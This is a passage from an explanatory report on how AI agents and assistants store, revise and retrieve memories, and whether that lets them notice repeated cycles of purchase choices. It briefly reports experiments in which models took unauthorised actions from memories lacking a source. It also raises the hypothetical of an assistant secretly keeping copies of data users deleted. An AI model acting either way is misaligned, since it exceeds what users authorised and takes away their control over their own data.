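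Zhan and colleagues also gave seven models a memory without its source and a task that required the remembered detail. The models took the action in 50.3% of cases where nobody had authorised it and in 49.4% of cases where the user had, so they did not distinguish the two. When the text of the memory named the source, unauthorised actions fell only to 40.5%. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) reports that fact extraction rewrote a casual, hedged remark as a confident, dated statement, and that agents relied on the statement equally often whether or not it named a source. Similarly, "let's try Cedar, it might be quicker" could become "Prefers Cedar (9 March)", and a one-week trial would then count as a firm preference in any later search for loops.

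A separate label showing each memory's type of source worked much better. Unauthorised actions fell to 5.8%, while the models still completed 53.9% of the authorised tasks. This favors recording the chooser in a separate field of a choice record rather than in a phrase inside the sentence. Software can also fill in the field automatically. In a test of the full process, one model identified the message behind each memory, and the software derived the label from whether the user, the assistant or a tool had written that message. Unauthorised actions fell from 16.9% to zero, and the completion rate for authorised tasks stayed at about 40%. That rate was low partly because the memory had kept only 256 of the 350 claims users had stated themselves, and a label can't restore the missing ones.

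## Notes that agents write for themselves

With a memory tool, the model doing the work decides when to save something from a session, whereas the products described so far leave this to separate software. The model uses tool calls, as it does when buying a hosting plan, to write notes to files that outlast the session and to read them in later sessions. On 9 March the agent could therefore record its swap while both plans, the fee and the reason were still in its context window.

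### What Anthropic's memory tool allows and encourages

Anthropic's *Memory tool* documents a version for all Claude models since Claude 4. The model works in a directory named `/memories` and has six commands:

| Command | Function | Possible effect on the record of earlier swaps |
|---|---|---|
| `view` | Lists the directory or shows a file | None |
| `create` | Makes a new file | Overwrites a file of the same name, if the developer allows it |
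| `insert` | Adds text at a chosen line | None; the new swap joins the old ones |
| `str_replace` | Replaces a passage in a file | Can turn "Birch" into "Cedar" |
| `delete` | Removes a file or directory | Removes every swap in it |
| `rename` | Renames or moves a file | None, if the agent still finds the file |

The files can hold any text, so a complete choice record fits on one line:

`2026-03-09: Birch -> Cedar, $5, agent's choice, Birch support slow`

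The `view` command shortens files of more than 16,000 characters. More than 200 such lines fit within that limit, and the model can request the rest of a longer file by line number. An agent that kept its swaps in one file would see them all together on 16 March without searching for each one.

But the tool doesn't require such a line. In Anthropic's example of `str_replace`, the model changes "Favorite color: blue" to "Favorite color: green", and the file then has no record of blue. Changing "Hosting plan: Birch" to "Hosting plan: Cedar" in the same way would leave no record of Birch.

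When a developer turns the tool on, Anthropic's service adds a short text to the model's standing instructions. It tells Claude to view the directory before doing anything else and to "record status / progress / thoughts etc" as it works, because its context window might be reset at any moment. The note "Site is on Cedar" satisfies the instruction to record status. Claude is also told to keep the directory organized. If the notes still become cluttered, Anthropic suggests telling the model to keep them up to date and letting it delete files that are no longer relevant. It also suggests that developers periodically delete files that haven't been accessed for a long time. This is good advice for most notes, but it gives a model good reason to delete its notes on a swap that it finished two weeks ago.

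For software projects that run over many sessions, Anthropic recommends a progress log of what the agent has completed and what remains. A hosting agent that kept such a log might write "moved to Birch" and then "moved to Cedar". The log would then be enough to reveal a later return to Birch, but it would reveal a return to Alder only if it also recorded Alder as the starting plan. Refused offers would probably not appear, since they are neither completed nor remaining work.

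Claude only requests file operations. The developer's program carries them out on the developer's own storage, so it can save a copy before each edit or refuse to delete a file. Anthropic also offers a hosted service, Managed Agents, where, as Anthropic's *Using agent memory* explains, every change to a memory creates a permanent version. A developer could use these versions to recover an overwritten line about Birch, but an agent that simply opens the file will presumably read only the current text.

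Anthropic's *Dreams* describes another feature, still in research preview, for stores that have filled up with duplicates and contradictions. Claude reads the store and transcripts of past sessions, then writes a reorganized store in which the latest value replaces outdated or contradicted entries. Two notes that put the site on Birch and then on Cedar would probably become one note about Cedar. The old store stays unchanged, so the agent loses the evidence only if it switches to the new one. The feature could also help reveal a cycle, because Claude reads the transcripts of many sessions together and Anthropic intends it to produce new insights as well as tidier notes. No published test shows whether Claude would notice that the choice of site had returned to where it started.

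Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, takes notes in a similar way. According to Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, Claude saves what it predicts will be useful in a future conversation, mostly "learnings and patterns" such as build commands and debugging insights. Each session starts by loading the first 200 lines or 25 KB of an index file, whichever comes first. Claude opens its other notes only as needed, so a list of past choices in one of those files would help only if Claude opened that file.

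Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* reports that the company's latest models are "more discerning about what to remember" for a given task. This may not help preserve evidence of cycles, since a model can easily judge a finished swap irrelevant to its current task.

### A month of trading with notes

*LIVEMACE* (Zhao, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents that kept notes while making a long series of choices. Its benchmark, LiveMACEBench, gave each agent a simulated account of $10,000 to trade six cryptocurrencies and 17 US stocks at live prices from 13 April to 13 May 2026. Every four hours the agent began a new round, in which it could study prices and news and trade as often as it liked. Its cash and holdings carried over between rounds.

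In the memory configuration, agents had one tool for searching their notes and another for adding to them. Each note contained a condition, what the agent observed under it, and a rule for similar situations. The researchers designed this memory to hold reusable experience "rather than event logs or individual decisions". The software rejected a new note if its text was too similar to an existing one. It ranked search results mainly by similarity to the query, with some extra weight for recent notes.

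Three language models then scored each sampled note from 0 to 5 on how widely its rule applied, whether it contained all three parts, and whether it covered a situation that the other notes did not. They were told that a memory should be a reusable rule "stripped of specific dates and prices". By that standard, "swapped Birch for Cedar on 9 March for $5" would be a bad memory. A high content score therefore suggests that the notes lack the details needed to find a cycle.

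The judges also examined a sample of searches. The usage score combines whether the agent searched at a sensible moment and whether the notes it found influenced its later reasoning and trades. The table gives both scores, from 0 to 1, along with each agent's return and the return of a matching agent without notes.

| Model | Searches | Notes stored | Content score | Usage score | Return with notes | Return without |
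|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 332 | 1 | 0.978 | 0.762 | 1.99% | 3.45% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 712 | 41 | 0.938 | 0.680 | 1.78% | −0.12% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 319 | 93 | 0.938 | 0.497 | 2.14% | 3.46% |
| Grok-4.20 | 291 | 12 | 0.760 | 0.855 | 0.84% | −2.07% |
| Qwen3-Max | 415 | 11 | 0.878 | 0.742 | 0.33% | 6.83% |

GPT-5.4 searched its notes 332 times and kept only one rule, which advised against buying Bitcoin or Ether after they had risen rapidly to near their recent highs. The paper also quotes a rule GPT-5.4 used for US stocks, which is hard to reconcile with its having kept only one. In 88% of the decisions the researchers analyzed, GPT-5.4 concluded that it had no new rule worth saving. Gemini-3.1-Pro kept 93 notes and made the least use of them.

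Grok-4.20 had the lowest content score and the highest usage score. One of its notes mentions Bitcoin approaching $80,000, a detail that the judges are instructed to count against it. A single note can't explain the score, but it shows that an agent may find a note useful partly because of its specific details.

All five agents with notes had smaller average losses in their worst 5% of hours than their counterparts without notes. The accounts weren't independent, since they traded in the same market over the same month. If they had been independent and notes made no difference, the chance of all five improving would have been one in 32. In four of the five pairs, the agent with notes also had a smaller maximum drawdown, which is the largest fall from an earlier high. DeepSeek-V3.2's was 0.13% with notes and 2.70% without.

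Caution seems to explain much of this. On 7 and 8 May, DeepSeek-V3.2 twice found a rule against buying when trading volume was very low, and left $9,330 in cash. The matching agent without notes held three cryptocurrencies and ended the month $185 behind. Similar caution cost Qwen3-Max money. It followed rules about holding small losers and taking profits on small winners, and so missed a rise in the cryptocurrency Solana that its counterpart without notes caught. Each configuration had only one account per model, so luck could explain much of any difference in returns.

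### The decision history that the agents kept

All the single-agent configurations started with a basic set of tools that included `get_history_decisions`, which returned an agent's recent trades with profit and loss figures. The memory configuration added its two tools to this set without removing any, so both its agents and the "memory-free" agents could look up recent trades. The comparison therefore shows what lessons add when agents already have access to their trading history. Zhao and colleagues did not test agents whose only record of the past was a list of lessons.

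That history would reveal a cycle only if it went back far enough and the agent consulted it, and the paper gives no figures for either. The paper also doesn't report any search for cycles, although the researchers saved every round in full. Moving from Bitcoin to Ether, then to Solana and back to Bitcoin takes three sales and three purchases. The trading rules for another configuration put fees and slippage (the gap between the expected price and the actual one) at about 0.15% per trade. At that rate, the six trades would cost about 0.9%, or $9 on a $1,000 position.

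However, the prices of these assets change constantly, so only the dates and prices of the trades could show whether buying one back was wasteful. The notes were supposed to omit those details.

The trading rules also discouraged "ping-pong" trades, in which the agent reverses its position in the same asset within 60 minutes. An agent can follow such a rule by checking when it last traded that asset. The rule would not catch the circle through Ether and Solana if each move came in a separate four-hour round.

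One failed run shows the danger of relying on the current state of an account. In a configuration with many extra tools, Gemini-3.1-Pro made a trade and then checked its holdings, but a fault caused the simulator to show the old ones. The agent relied on this display, assumed that the trade was delayed, and placed it again several times. Zhao and colleagues discarded the run and fixed the fault.

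### What repeated rewriting does to notes

Agents can also damage their notes by revising them. In *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) studied consolidation, in which a model rewrites or merges stored memories into more general ones. Their main test used ARC-AGI puzzles, in which the solver sees pairs of colored grids and must work out the rule that turns one grid into the other.

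The researchers picked 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without memory. They gave it the puzzles one at a time, with correct solutions, and had it update a set of written strategies after each one. After ten rounds, GPT-5.4 used the strategies to attempt the same 19 puzzles and solved only about 54% of them. Over ten repeats of the experiment, it solved an average of 55.8%. The paper's abstract mistakenly gives 54% as the share it failed.

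The fall from 100% exaggerates the damage, because the researchers chose puzzles that the model had already solved, and some of those successes were probably luck. A larger set of 33 puzzles, which GPT-5.4 solved at least half the time without memory, gives a fairer comparison. Over ten runs, it solved an average of 58.5% of this set without memory, 55.1% after one round of consolidation and 38.5% after ten rounds. After ten rounds, it failed 13 of the puzzles in every run.

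Writing the strategies in a single pass over all 19 puzzles did less harm than updating them repeatedly. With the single-pass strategies, GPT-5.4 solved 18 of the puzzles in the original experiment and averaged 70% in the repeats. The puzzles and solutions were the same, so the repeated updating caused the extra loss.

Stronger models with more freedom had the same problem. Zhang and colleagues ran four models in the coding agent OpenCode, each with its largest reasoning budget and full control over what to write, revise and delete. The table shows the share of 50 test puzzles they solved.

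| Model | Without memory | Best result | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

The best result is the highest of several measurements, so chance alone would produce some decline from it. Comparing the notes with no memory avoids this problem and gives more mixed results. After 400 steps, the notes still helped Claude Sonnet 5, made no difference to GLM 5.2 and hurt the other two models.

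To find out which part of the updating did the damage, the researchers changed what GPT-5.4 could see and do when it revised its strategies:

| What the model could do | Puzzles solved after 400 steps |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing entries | 43.2% |
| Only add entries, with the old ones in view | 50.0% |
| Add and delete entries, but not rewrite them | 64.0% |
| Only add entries, with the old ones hidden | 70.0% |
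| Keep the original puzzles and solutions | 76.6% |

The three middle figures have no error margins. Without any memory, GPT-5.4 averaged 38.6%, so even the worst method helped a little on these test puzzles. Keeping the original examples nearly doubled the score. When the researchers let the model choose between keeping, deleting and consolidating, it filled most of its memory with original examples and consolidated sparingly. Turning consolidation off did not hurt performance.

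Puzzles and trades differ most in how deleting entries affects them. On puzzles, letting the model delete entries raised its score from 50% to 64%, probably because this removed bad advice. In the three-swap example, deleting the entry for 2 March removes the only link between Birch and Alder, and no general advice about hosting can replace it.

Original records also did well outside puzzles. In ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, GPT-5.4-mini completed 52% of tasks without memory and 91% with short logs of individual past attempts. Three methods that distilled lessons from the same attempts reached between 57% and 75%. The logs were summaries, but each described a single attempt, much as a choice record describes a single choice. But lessons sometimes did better than logs. In AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated apps, Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 74% of tasks with one kind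 of distilled lessons and at most 70% with logs.

None of these experiments measured whether an agent could still name an earlier choice, but the stored texts show how such details disappear. In ScienceWorld, a game of school science experiments, one agent's notes after ten rounds listed the green box as a possible place for an object that conducts electricity. After 20 rounds, the notes referred only to "the matching box". That change is reasonable if the color varies from task to task, but a model that made the same change to a note about hosting might write "moved to a better plan" without naming either plan.

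### Useful lessons and missing trades

Lessons are useful because they leave out details specific to one occasion. GPT-5.4's trading rule stayed relevant for a month partly because it referred to a "recent high" instead of a fixed price, and that high rose with Bitcoin. But the details that lessons leave out are needed to find cycles.

The hosting agent's note for 9 March, written in the format of LiveMACEBench, might read: "The plan's support is slow and another plan has quicker support for $5; support improved after moving; pay small fees to fix known weaknesses." This is a fair lesson from that swap and could well help the firm in future. The same lesson also supports going back to Alder on 16 March, because Alder has fewer outages than Cedar. An agent with this note may be more likely to complete the loop than one with no notes.

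A lesson such as "stay on each plan for at least a month" would have stopped the agent on 9 March, when it had lost only $5. The agent needs only the date of its last move to follow this lesson. But like the cautious trading rules, it would also block moves that are worth the fee. The rule against paying to return to a plan unless something has changed is more precise, but the agent can follow it only if its notes show which plans the site has already left and why.

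An agent can learn such a lesson from its own mistake only if it still has a record of the mistake. If it distills each session separately and discards the details, it never finds a loop to learn from. Zhang and colleagues recommend keeping the original episodes as evidence and consolidating selectively, after some delay. For trades, even a long delay carries some risk, because a new offer can make an old trade part of a loop.

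An agent can keep both lessons and records, as the trading agents did, and recording three swaps takes only three lines. But neither study rewarded agents for keeping such records. A developer who tuned an agent's notes to score well on LiveMACEBench's content measure would teach the agent to leave out the $5 fee and the date.

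## Memory features in ChatGPT, Claude and other assistants

People who use ChatGPT, Claude or Google's Gemini don't design the memory themselves. The company decides what its software saves, and users can correct the result, delete it or switch it off. In these products, a swap from 2 March can reach a chat on 16 March in three ways:

- The software has saved something about the swap in a memory that it draws on in new chats.
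- The software finds the old chat in which the user or the assistant mentioned the swap.
- The software looks up a record outside the assistant, such as an order history or a receipt in the user's email.

A swap that is missing from the memory may still be recorded in an old chat or an order history.

### How ChatGPT's memory has changed

OpenAI's *Dreaming* describes three versions of ChatGPT's memory. In 2024, ChatGPT began writing short notes called saved memories, but only during a conversation and usually only after a strong cue, such as "remember I'm traveling to Singapore in July". The notes often went out of date. In April 2025, OpenAI added "dreaming", a background process that reads across many past chats and works out what to remember without a request. A more capable version of dreaming followed in June 2026.

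OpenAI wants ChatGPT's memory to carry useful context forward, follow the user's preferences and constraints, and stay current as time passes. Neowin's *OpenAI is rolling out a major upgrade to ChatGPT memory* gives the scores from OpenAI's internal evaluations.

| Aim | OpenAI's illustration | 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carry context forward | Recommends equipment that fits the camera the user described earlier | 67.9% | 82.8% |
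| Follow preferences | Suggests vegetarian meals to a vegetarian | 55.3% | 71.3% |
| Stay current | Suggests takeaway food near home once a trip to Singapore is over | 52.2% | 75.1% |

None of the three aims is to keep a history of choices. A question like "Which hosting plans have I used?" would count as factual recall, but OpenAI gives no example like it. An assistant that knew only the site's current plan could do well on questions like those in the table.

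As a rough illustration, if the recall score applied to past swaps and ChatGPT remembered or forgot each one independently, then on 16 March it would remember both earlier swaps in 69% of cases, compared with 46% for the 2025 version. The real figure could be much lower, because a finished swap is useful for far fewer requests than someone's camera model.

### What the Singapore example keeps and drops

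OpenAI illustrates the third aim with a memory that reads "You're going to Singapore in July". After the trip, dreaming changes it to "You went to Singapore in July 2026". The new sentence adds the year but drops the fact that the trip was once only a plan, which few users will miss.

Records of hosting swaps would survive this kind of revision fairly well. "Moving the site to Birch on 2 March" might become "moved the site to Birch in March 2026", which still describes an event and names the plan. But the swap to Cedar a week later makes Birch out of date, whereas nothing that happens later conflicts with a trip to Singapore. ChatGPT might then write "moved to Birch, then to Cedar" or "the site is on Cedar". OpenAI's documentation has no example with two successive choices, so it doesn't show which is more likely.

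The Singapore sentence also never included an alternative, so if the user had picked Singapore over Tokyo, neither version would show it. A memory in this style would record that the site moved to Birch but not that it left Alder.

A revision based on the calendar could even add a link that never existed. OpenAI does not say whether dreaming waits for evidence that the trip took place. If the firm planned a move to Cedar for 9 March and then cancelled it without telling ChatGPT, the memory might later record the move as completed.

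OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT* states that memory "does not retain every detail from every conversation". What ChatGPT learns from old chats can change as it updates what it treats as most useful. Users can read a summary of the memory, but it omits some details, so a swap missing from the summary may still be in the memory.

Where the option is available, users can switch back to the older list of saved memories, which is better for deliberately recording swaps. A user could write "remember that on 2 March I moved the site from Alder to Birch for $5", and ChatGPT would store it as a separate item. Some plans also offer a version history for saved memories, which might show an item's earlier text if a later swap changed it.

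### Topics in Claude and categories in Gemini

According to Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context*, Claude saves its memory as separate topics while the user chats. Users can open, edit or delete each topic. A small number of organisations still use an older system, which instead writes one summary across the user's chats and updates it every 24 hours.

In Anthropic's example of the new system, a deadline moves and Claude already has the new date in the next conversation. The example doesn't show whether the old date stays in memory. Similarly, when a user swaps one website plan for another, Claude might add the swap to a topic about the website or replace the old plan with the new one.

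On paid plans, Claude can also search old chats when the user asks, and it links to the chats it used. The search reaches the original conversation, so it could recover a $5 fee that Claude left out of the topic.

Google introduced a similar view of Gemini's memory in November 2026. *Google rolls out Gemini Memory summary* (Keverenge, 2026) describes categories for the user's background, relationships, work, interests and preferences. A finished purchase doesn't clearly fit any of them. It is also unlike the details Google suggests saving in *Save info and reference past chats in Gemini Apps*, such as a preference for vegetarian recipes or the lack of a car.

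Gemini lets users check the history of changes to its memory of them. Like Mem0's record of changes, this history might show plans that are no longer in the current summary. Keverenge does not report whether Gemini itself can consult it.

### The three swaps as the user's own choices

Suppose the user makes all three swaps and mentions each one to the assistant in a separate chat. No published test covers this case for any of these products. The table shows what the documentation suggests might be available to the assistant on 16 March, just before the third swap.

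| Place | Probably there | May be missing |
|---|---|---|
| Memory | The site is on Cedar | Alder, the fees, the order of the swaps |
| Old chats | What the user wrote on 2 and 9 March | Anything the user didn't mention, perhaps including the plan given up |
| Outside records | Two orders, with dates and fees | The user's reasons and any refused offers |

An assistant could find the fees in emailed receipts. ChatGPT can draw on connected apps such as Gmail, depending on the user's plan and region. Gemini's Personal Intelligence feature can also draw on Gmail, and Google lets users connect their saved data from Search, Maps and Shopping. A receipt for the move to Cedar might mention Birch only if the host prints the old plan on it.

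Google deletes a user's Gemini activity after 18 months by default, according to its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026). The user can change the period to 3 or 36 months or turn off automatic deletion. The default makes no difference to swaps a week apart, but it can erase evidence of swaps a year apart. If a firm reviewed its hosting every year and made the swaps on 2 March of 2025, 2026 and 2027, Google would delete the first chat in September 2026, six months before the third swap completed the cycle.

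### The three swaps as the assistant's purchases

These memories are mainly about the user. OpenAI describes its summary as the highlights of what ChatGPT knows "about you", and Google describes Gemini's in nearly the same words. If an assistant picks Cedar on its own, that choice is not a fact about the user, so the software might leave it out. Or it might save the choice as "prefers Cedar", wrongly attributing it to the user. The extraction prompts that Zhan and colleagues tested often made this kind of error with unconfirmed claims.

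Google gives the most detail about purchases. When a user adds products to a Google shopping basket from Gemini, Google saves the basket and order data in Google Wallet. If the user pays with Google Pay, the transaction also appears in their Google Pay activity. Deleting the Gemini activity does not delete the data in these other services, so the record of an order can remain after the conversation that led to it is deleted.

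A hosting plan would probably not pass through a Google basket, but Gemini might buy one directly from the host, since it can use a remote browser to carry out tasks on other companies' websites. The host would then have the order, and Gemini's activity would include a record of the task. Google says it collects the steps its technology takes and the model's "thinking steps". These could include the offers Gemini turned down and its reasons, which no receipt contains. Google does not say whether Gemini can read the earlier steps when it starts a new task.

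The order history may not show whether the user or Gemini chose the plan. Google warns that Gemini can make purchases unexpectedly and tells users to supervise it closely, but does not say whether an order in Wallet shows that Gemini picked the product.

Claude's chat shares a memory with Claude Cowork, where users give Claude longer tasks. Anthropic says that information from Cowork tasks carries over to chat, so a swap that Claude made in Cowork on 2 March could still be in its memory a week later. Cowork uses this memory only when it runs in the cloud, not on the user's own computer.

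Another exception covers chats in which Claude has used financial accounts that the user linked to a feature called Personal Finance. Anthropic has designed Claude to save nothing from these chats to memory and not to search them later. If Claude looked up the hosting fee this way on 9 March, the whole conversation would be unavailable to Claude the following week, including the part about choosing Cedar over Birch. The rule protects bank data, but it also keeps Claude from recalling some of the chats most likely to contain exact payments.

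OpenAI's memory documentation does not describe any record of purchases that ChatGPT makes. A purchase may leave evidence in the chat and with the seller, but a user can't conclude from the documentation that ChatGPT's memory also includes the purchase.

### How deletion and separation break a series of swaps

Users can keep a chat out of memory or remove it afterwards, but the effect differs between products. The table compares the current rules for ChatGPT and for Claude's newer system.

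| User's action | ChatGPT | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| Deletes an old chat | A saved memory made from it remains | Topics made from it remain |
| Uses a temporary or incognito chat | The chat can read the memory but not add to it | Claude saves nothing and can't search the chat later |
| Turns memory off for one chat | Available for temporary chats | Claude saves nothing to memory but can search the chat later |
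| Turns memory back on after a break | ChatGPT may learn from chats still in the history | Claude does not add chats from a pause to its memory |

If a user discusses the swap to Cedar in a temporary ChatGPT conversation, that step will be missing from ChatGPT's memory. During that chat, ChatGPT might have access to the site's earlier move from Alder to Birch. A week later, its memory would still list the site as being on Birch, and the user's question about leaving Cedar would be the only sign of the missing step. OpenAI's *Temporary chat in ChatGPT* says the user can later save the chat as a regular one, which would make it available to memory.

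Deleting a chat can also remove the reason for a choice while leaving the record of the choice. According to OpenAI's *Memory and new controls for ChatGPT* (2024), deleting a chat doesn't erase the memories made from it. Suppose the user explains in one chat that Alder fixed its outages on 12 March, and ChatGPT saves only "moved back to Alder". If the user then deletes the chat, the memory remains without the explanation, and a reasonable return to Alder may look like a mistake. Users can't restore a deleted chat, according to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, so they can't go back to it for the explanation.

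Projects, which group related chats and files, can split the record of a series of swaps. OpenAI's *Projects in ChatGPT* describes a project-only memory setting that stops chats in a project from referring to conversations outside it, and outside chats from referring to those in the project. If the user discusses Birch in the project and Cedar elsewhere, neither set of chats includes both swaps. Changing an existing project to this setting also removes its information from the memory used outside.

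Shared projects in ChatGPT always use project-only memory. Several people may chat in the same project, so their combined choices can form a cycle even if no one person's choices do. On the web, users can hover over an icon to see who started each chat. OpenAI does not say whether the model also receives this information when it reads those chats.

Claude's projects are less strictly separate. Claude can use a project's memory in chats outside the project unless the user turns this off, but it can search a project's old chats only from within that project. Outside the project, Claude might therefore remember a swap but be unable to find the original chat. As recently as August 2026, Anthropic described each project's memory as separate from everything else.

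Some of Anthropic's business customers can also set a time limit, after which the software deletes any memory entry it hasn't updated. It may also remove parts of an entry and leave the rest. An entry that read "moved from Alder to Birch in March, now on Cedar" could lose its first half and still look complete.

### Why users may want the evidence gone

Purchases can reveal an illness, a debt or a surprise present. By default, Claude does not save topics such as health, religion and politics. Users who turn this option on can turn it off again and have the entries removed. Google's human reviewers read some Gemini chats to help improve its services, and Google may keep those chats for up to three years. Gemini also takes information from connected apps, so its memory may contain things the user never typed into a chat (Ellis, 2026, *How to see and delete what Gemini knows about you*).

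Keeping projects apart has uses beyond secrecy. OpenAI recommends project-only memory for keeping clear boundaries between areas of work. If a consultant manages websites for two competing firms, one client's hosting costs should not appear in advice to the other, even if the assistant then misses a cycle of choices.

Extra copies help preserve the record of a swap, but they also make it harder to delete. To remove something Gemini learned from a connected app, the user must delete every chat that contains it and disconnect the app. Google explains that after only one of these steps, Gemini may still find the information in the other place. ChatGPT users may likewise have to delete a saved memory, the original chat, a file and an email. If an assistant secretly kept its own copy to look for cyclic choices, the information would remain even after the user had deleted every other copy, and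 few users would accept that to avoid losing $15.

Ellis told Gemini to delete the fact that Ellis had two cats. Gemini could then no longer say how many cats there were, but it could still report that Ellis had changed something about cats. If the same happened with a hosting swap, the assistant's memory would show that its record of the website had a gap, but not which plan was missing. That would at least be a reason not to treat the record as complete. Ellis tried this only once, and found Gemini's memory inconsistent in general.

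Some Gemini users used to give up their chat history to keep it out of AI training. Under Google's October 2026 rules, they could opt out by turning off the Keep activity setting, but their future chats then disappeared after 72 hours. In November, Google began to let users keep their history without allowing it to be used for training, as Bonggolto (2026) reported in *You can now keep your Gemini history without feeding Google’s training pipeline*. Users who choose this option still have a record of their old swaps.

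### What the companies leave undisclosed

OpenAI has not published the rules dreaming uses to select what to keep, or the questions used for its three scores. It also doesn't say whether it keeps the earlier wording anywhere after a revision. Anthropic does not explain when Claude adds to a topic and when it replaces the old text. Google says users can view and edit the memory summary, but does not explain how Gemini handles conflicting preferences. None of the three companies reports a test with a series of related choices in its documentation.

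Users can check some of this by exporting Claude's memory after each swap and comparing the files, because Anthropic includes all memory data in its exports. If Alder appeared in the first file but not the second, the user would know that the 9 March update had removed it. Comparing ChatGPT's summaries would be less conclusive, because Alder might be missing from the summary but still be in the memory.

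## Whether the stored trades are retrieved together and recognised as a cycle

Suppose a store accurately records both plans, the fee and the date of every swap. On 16 March, the software must still load the right records into the context window, and the model must identify the loop they form with the new offer. Researchers have measured both steps, but mostly with questions about conversations and users' preferences, not trades.

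### How a similarity search picks records

A large store doesn't fit into the context window, so the software searches it. An embedding model converts each entry into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The software converts the query in the same way and compares the lists, usually by cosine similarity:

similarity(q, m) = (q · m) / (|q| |m|)

Here q is the list for the query and m is the list for a stored entry. The score is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction and close to 0 if the texts have little in common. Top-k retrieval loads only the k entries with the highest scores. Yuan, Su and Yao (2026), in *Diagnosing Retrieval vs. Utilization Bottlenecks in LLM Agent Memory*, describe ranking by cosine similarity as the default in most deployed memory systems, and they set k to 5 in their own experiments.

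The software scores each entry separately. It doesn't check whether the five entries belong together, or whether a sixth would complete them.

If the query is the offer "swap Cedar for Alder for $5?", the record of 2 March matches it on Alder and the record of 9 March matches it on Cedar. But only five entries are retrieved, and other entries about these plans, such as support tickets for Cedar or notes on Alder's outages, could rank above either record.

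Longer cycles are harder to retrieve. For example, the site might move from Alder to Birch to Cedar to Dogwood, and the host might then offer a swap from Dogwood back to Alder.

| Stored swap | Plan it shares with the offer |
|---|---|
| Alder to Birch | Alder |
| Birch to Cedar | None |
| Cedar to Dogwood | Dogwood |

The loop depends on the swap from Birch to Cedar as much as on the others, but the record of that swap names neither plan in the closing offer. A cycle of n links contains n − 3 such links, because each of the two plans in the closing offer appears in only one earlier link. There is one in a cycle of four and seven in a cycle of ten. The search may still find the Birch-to-Cedar record because it describes a $5 hosting swap, but the records for the firm's other websites also describe $5 hosting swaps.

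Searching by keyword doesn't solve this, because the record still shares no plan name with the offer. An agent could instead search several times. A search for Dogwood would return the swap from Cedar, a search for Cedar would return the swap from Birch, and a search for Birch would lead back to Alder. But the agent would need a reason to start searching, and one failed search would break the chain. When Salle and colleagues saved agents' full history to a file, scores did not improve, and the agents may never have opened the file.

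When the swaps for one site form an unbroken series, though, the record of 2 March is enough to show the return to Alder. The agent needs the record of every choice in a cycle to calculate what the cycle cost, or to find a cycle among separate decisions, such as which plan to use for each new site.

### How often every link comes back

*Remember the Decision, Not the Description*, which introduced DeMem, measured how much of the necessary evidence different methods retrieve. It used LoCoMo, a benchmark of questions about ten conversations, each with about 600 turns spread over many sessions. Some questions are annotated with the smallest set of turns needed to answer them. The table gives the share of those turns that each method retrieved when every method could load the same amount of text.

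| Method | All questions | Questions about time | Questions that combine facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity, top k | 66% | 54% | 61% |
| Keywords, top k | 63% | 51% | 58% |
| DeMem | 83% | 81% | 79% |
| Selection using the annotations | 89% | 88% | 85% |

Similarity search did worst on questions about time and questions that combine facts, and finding a cycle involves both.

Another test in the paper measured whether similar parts of a conversation tend to be useful together. For 1,000 pairs of questions, it compared the similarity of the conversation segments behind them with whether a model could still answer both questions after their evidence was merged and cut to the usual length. The rank correlation between similarity and success was only 0.103, on a scale where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. For questions about time, there was no detectable relation. Whether two questions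 can share a short memory isn't quite the same as whether two trades belong to one loop, so the retrieval figures are the better guide.

Those figures are averages over single pieces of evidence, while a cycle may need all of its links at once. If a search finds each link with probability r, and misses are independent, it finds all n links with probability rⁿ:

| Method | One link | Two links | Three links | Five links |
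|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity, top k | 66% | 44% | 29% | 13% |
| DeMem | 83% | 69% | 57% | 39% |

The two-link column applies to the agent on 16 March, because the offer it is considering is the third link. The three-link column applies to someone who reviews the swaps afterwards.

These figures assume that each link is found or missed independently of the others, and the real figures could be very different. If a search always found either all three links or none, similarity search would find the whole loop 66% of the time. If misses coincided as rarely as possible, it would never find the whole loop, because each link is missed 34% of the time, which is enough for every search to miss at least one. For DeMem, the range is 49% to 83%. Records of trades in a standard format may well be retrieved together, since one query would match them all about equally. Links that name neither plan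 in the offer would lower the rate, but nobody has measured either effect.

To see why similarity search fails, the paper examined 127 questions that similarity search got wrong and DeMem got right. The evidence was absent in 74 cases, and irrelevant text crowded it out in another 34. The sample is biased towards retrieval as the explanation, because it includes only questions that DeMem answered correctly by organising and selecting the evidence differently.

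### Failures to find and failures to use

Yuan and colleagues tried to separate errors in finding memories from errors in using them. They stored the LoCoMo conversations in three ways and searched each store in three ways. GPT-5-mini answered the questions in every case. The combined search took the top ten entries by similarity and the top ten by keyword, then had GPT-5.2 choose the best five. The table shows the share of 1,540 questions answered correctly.

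| Stored as | Similarity | Keywords | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw pieces of three turns | 77.9% | 59.2% | 81.1% |
| Extracted facts | 72.2% | 49.4% | 77.3% |
| Session summaries | 70.1% | 62.7% | 73.3% |

The search method mattered more than the storage method. Across the nine combinations of the two, Yuan and colleagues attributed wrong answers to retrieval failures in 11% to 46% of all questions, and to poor use of a retrieved memory in 4% to 8%.

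These categories don't fit cycles well. A retrieval failure here includes cases where the store never held the detail. A failure of use means the model answered wrongly after receiving at least one relevant entry, even if the question needed three. Even in the best combination, only 29% of the retrieved entries were relevant, or about one and a half out of five. An agent usually needs at least two entries to recognise a cycle, whereas one may be enough to answer a question about someone's holiday.

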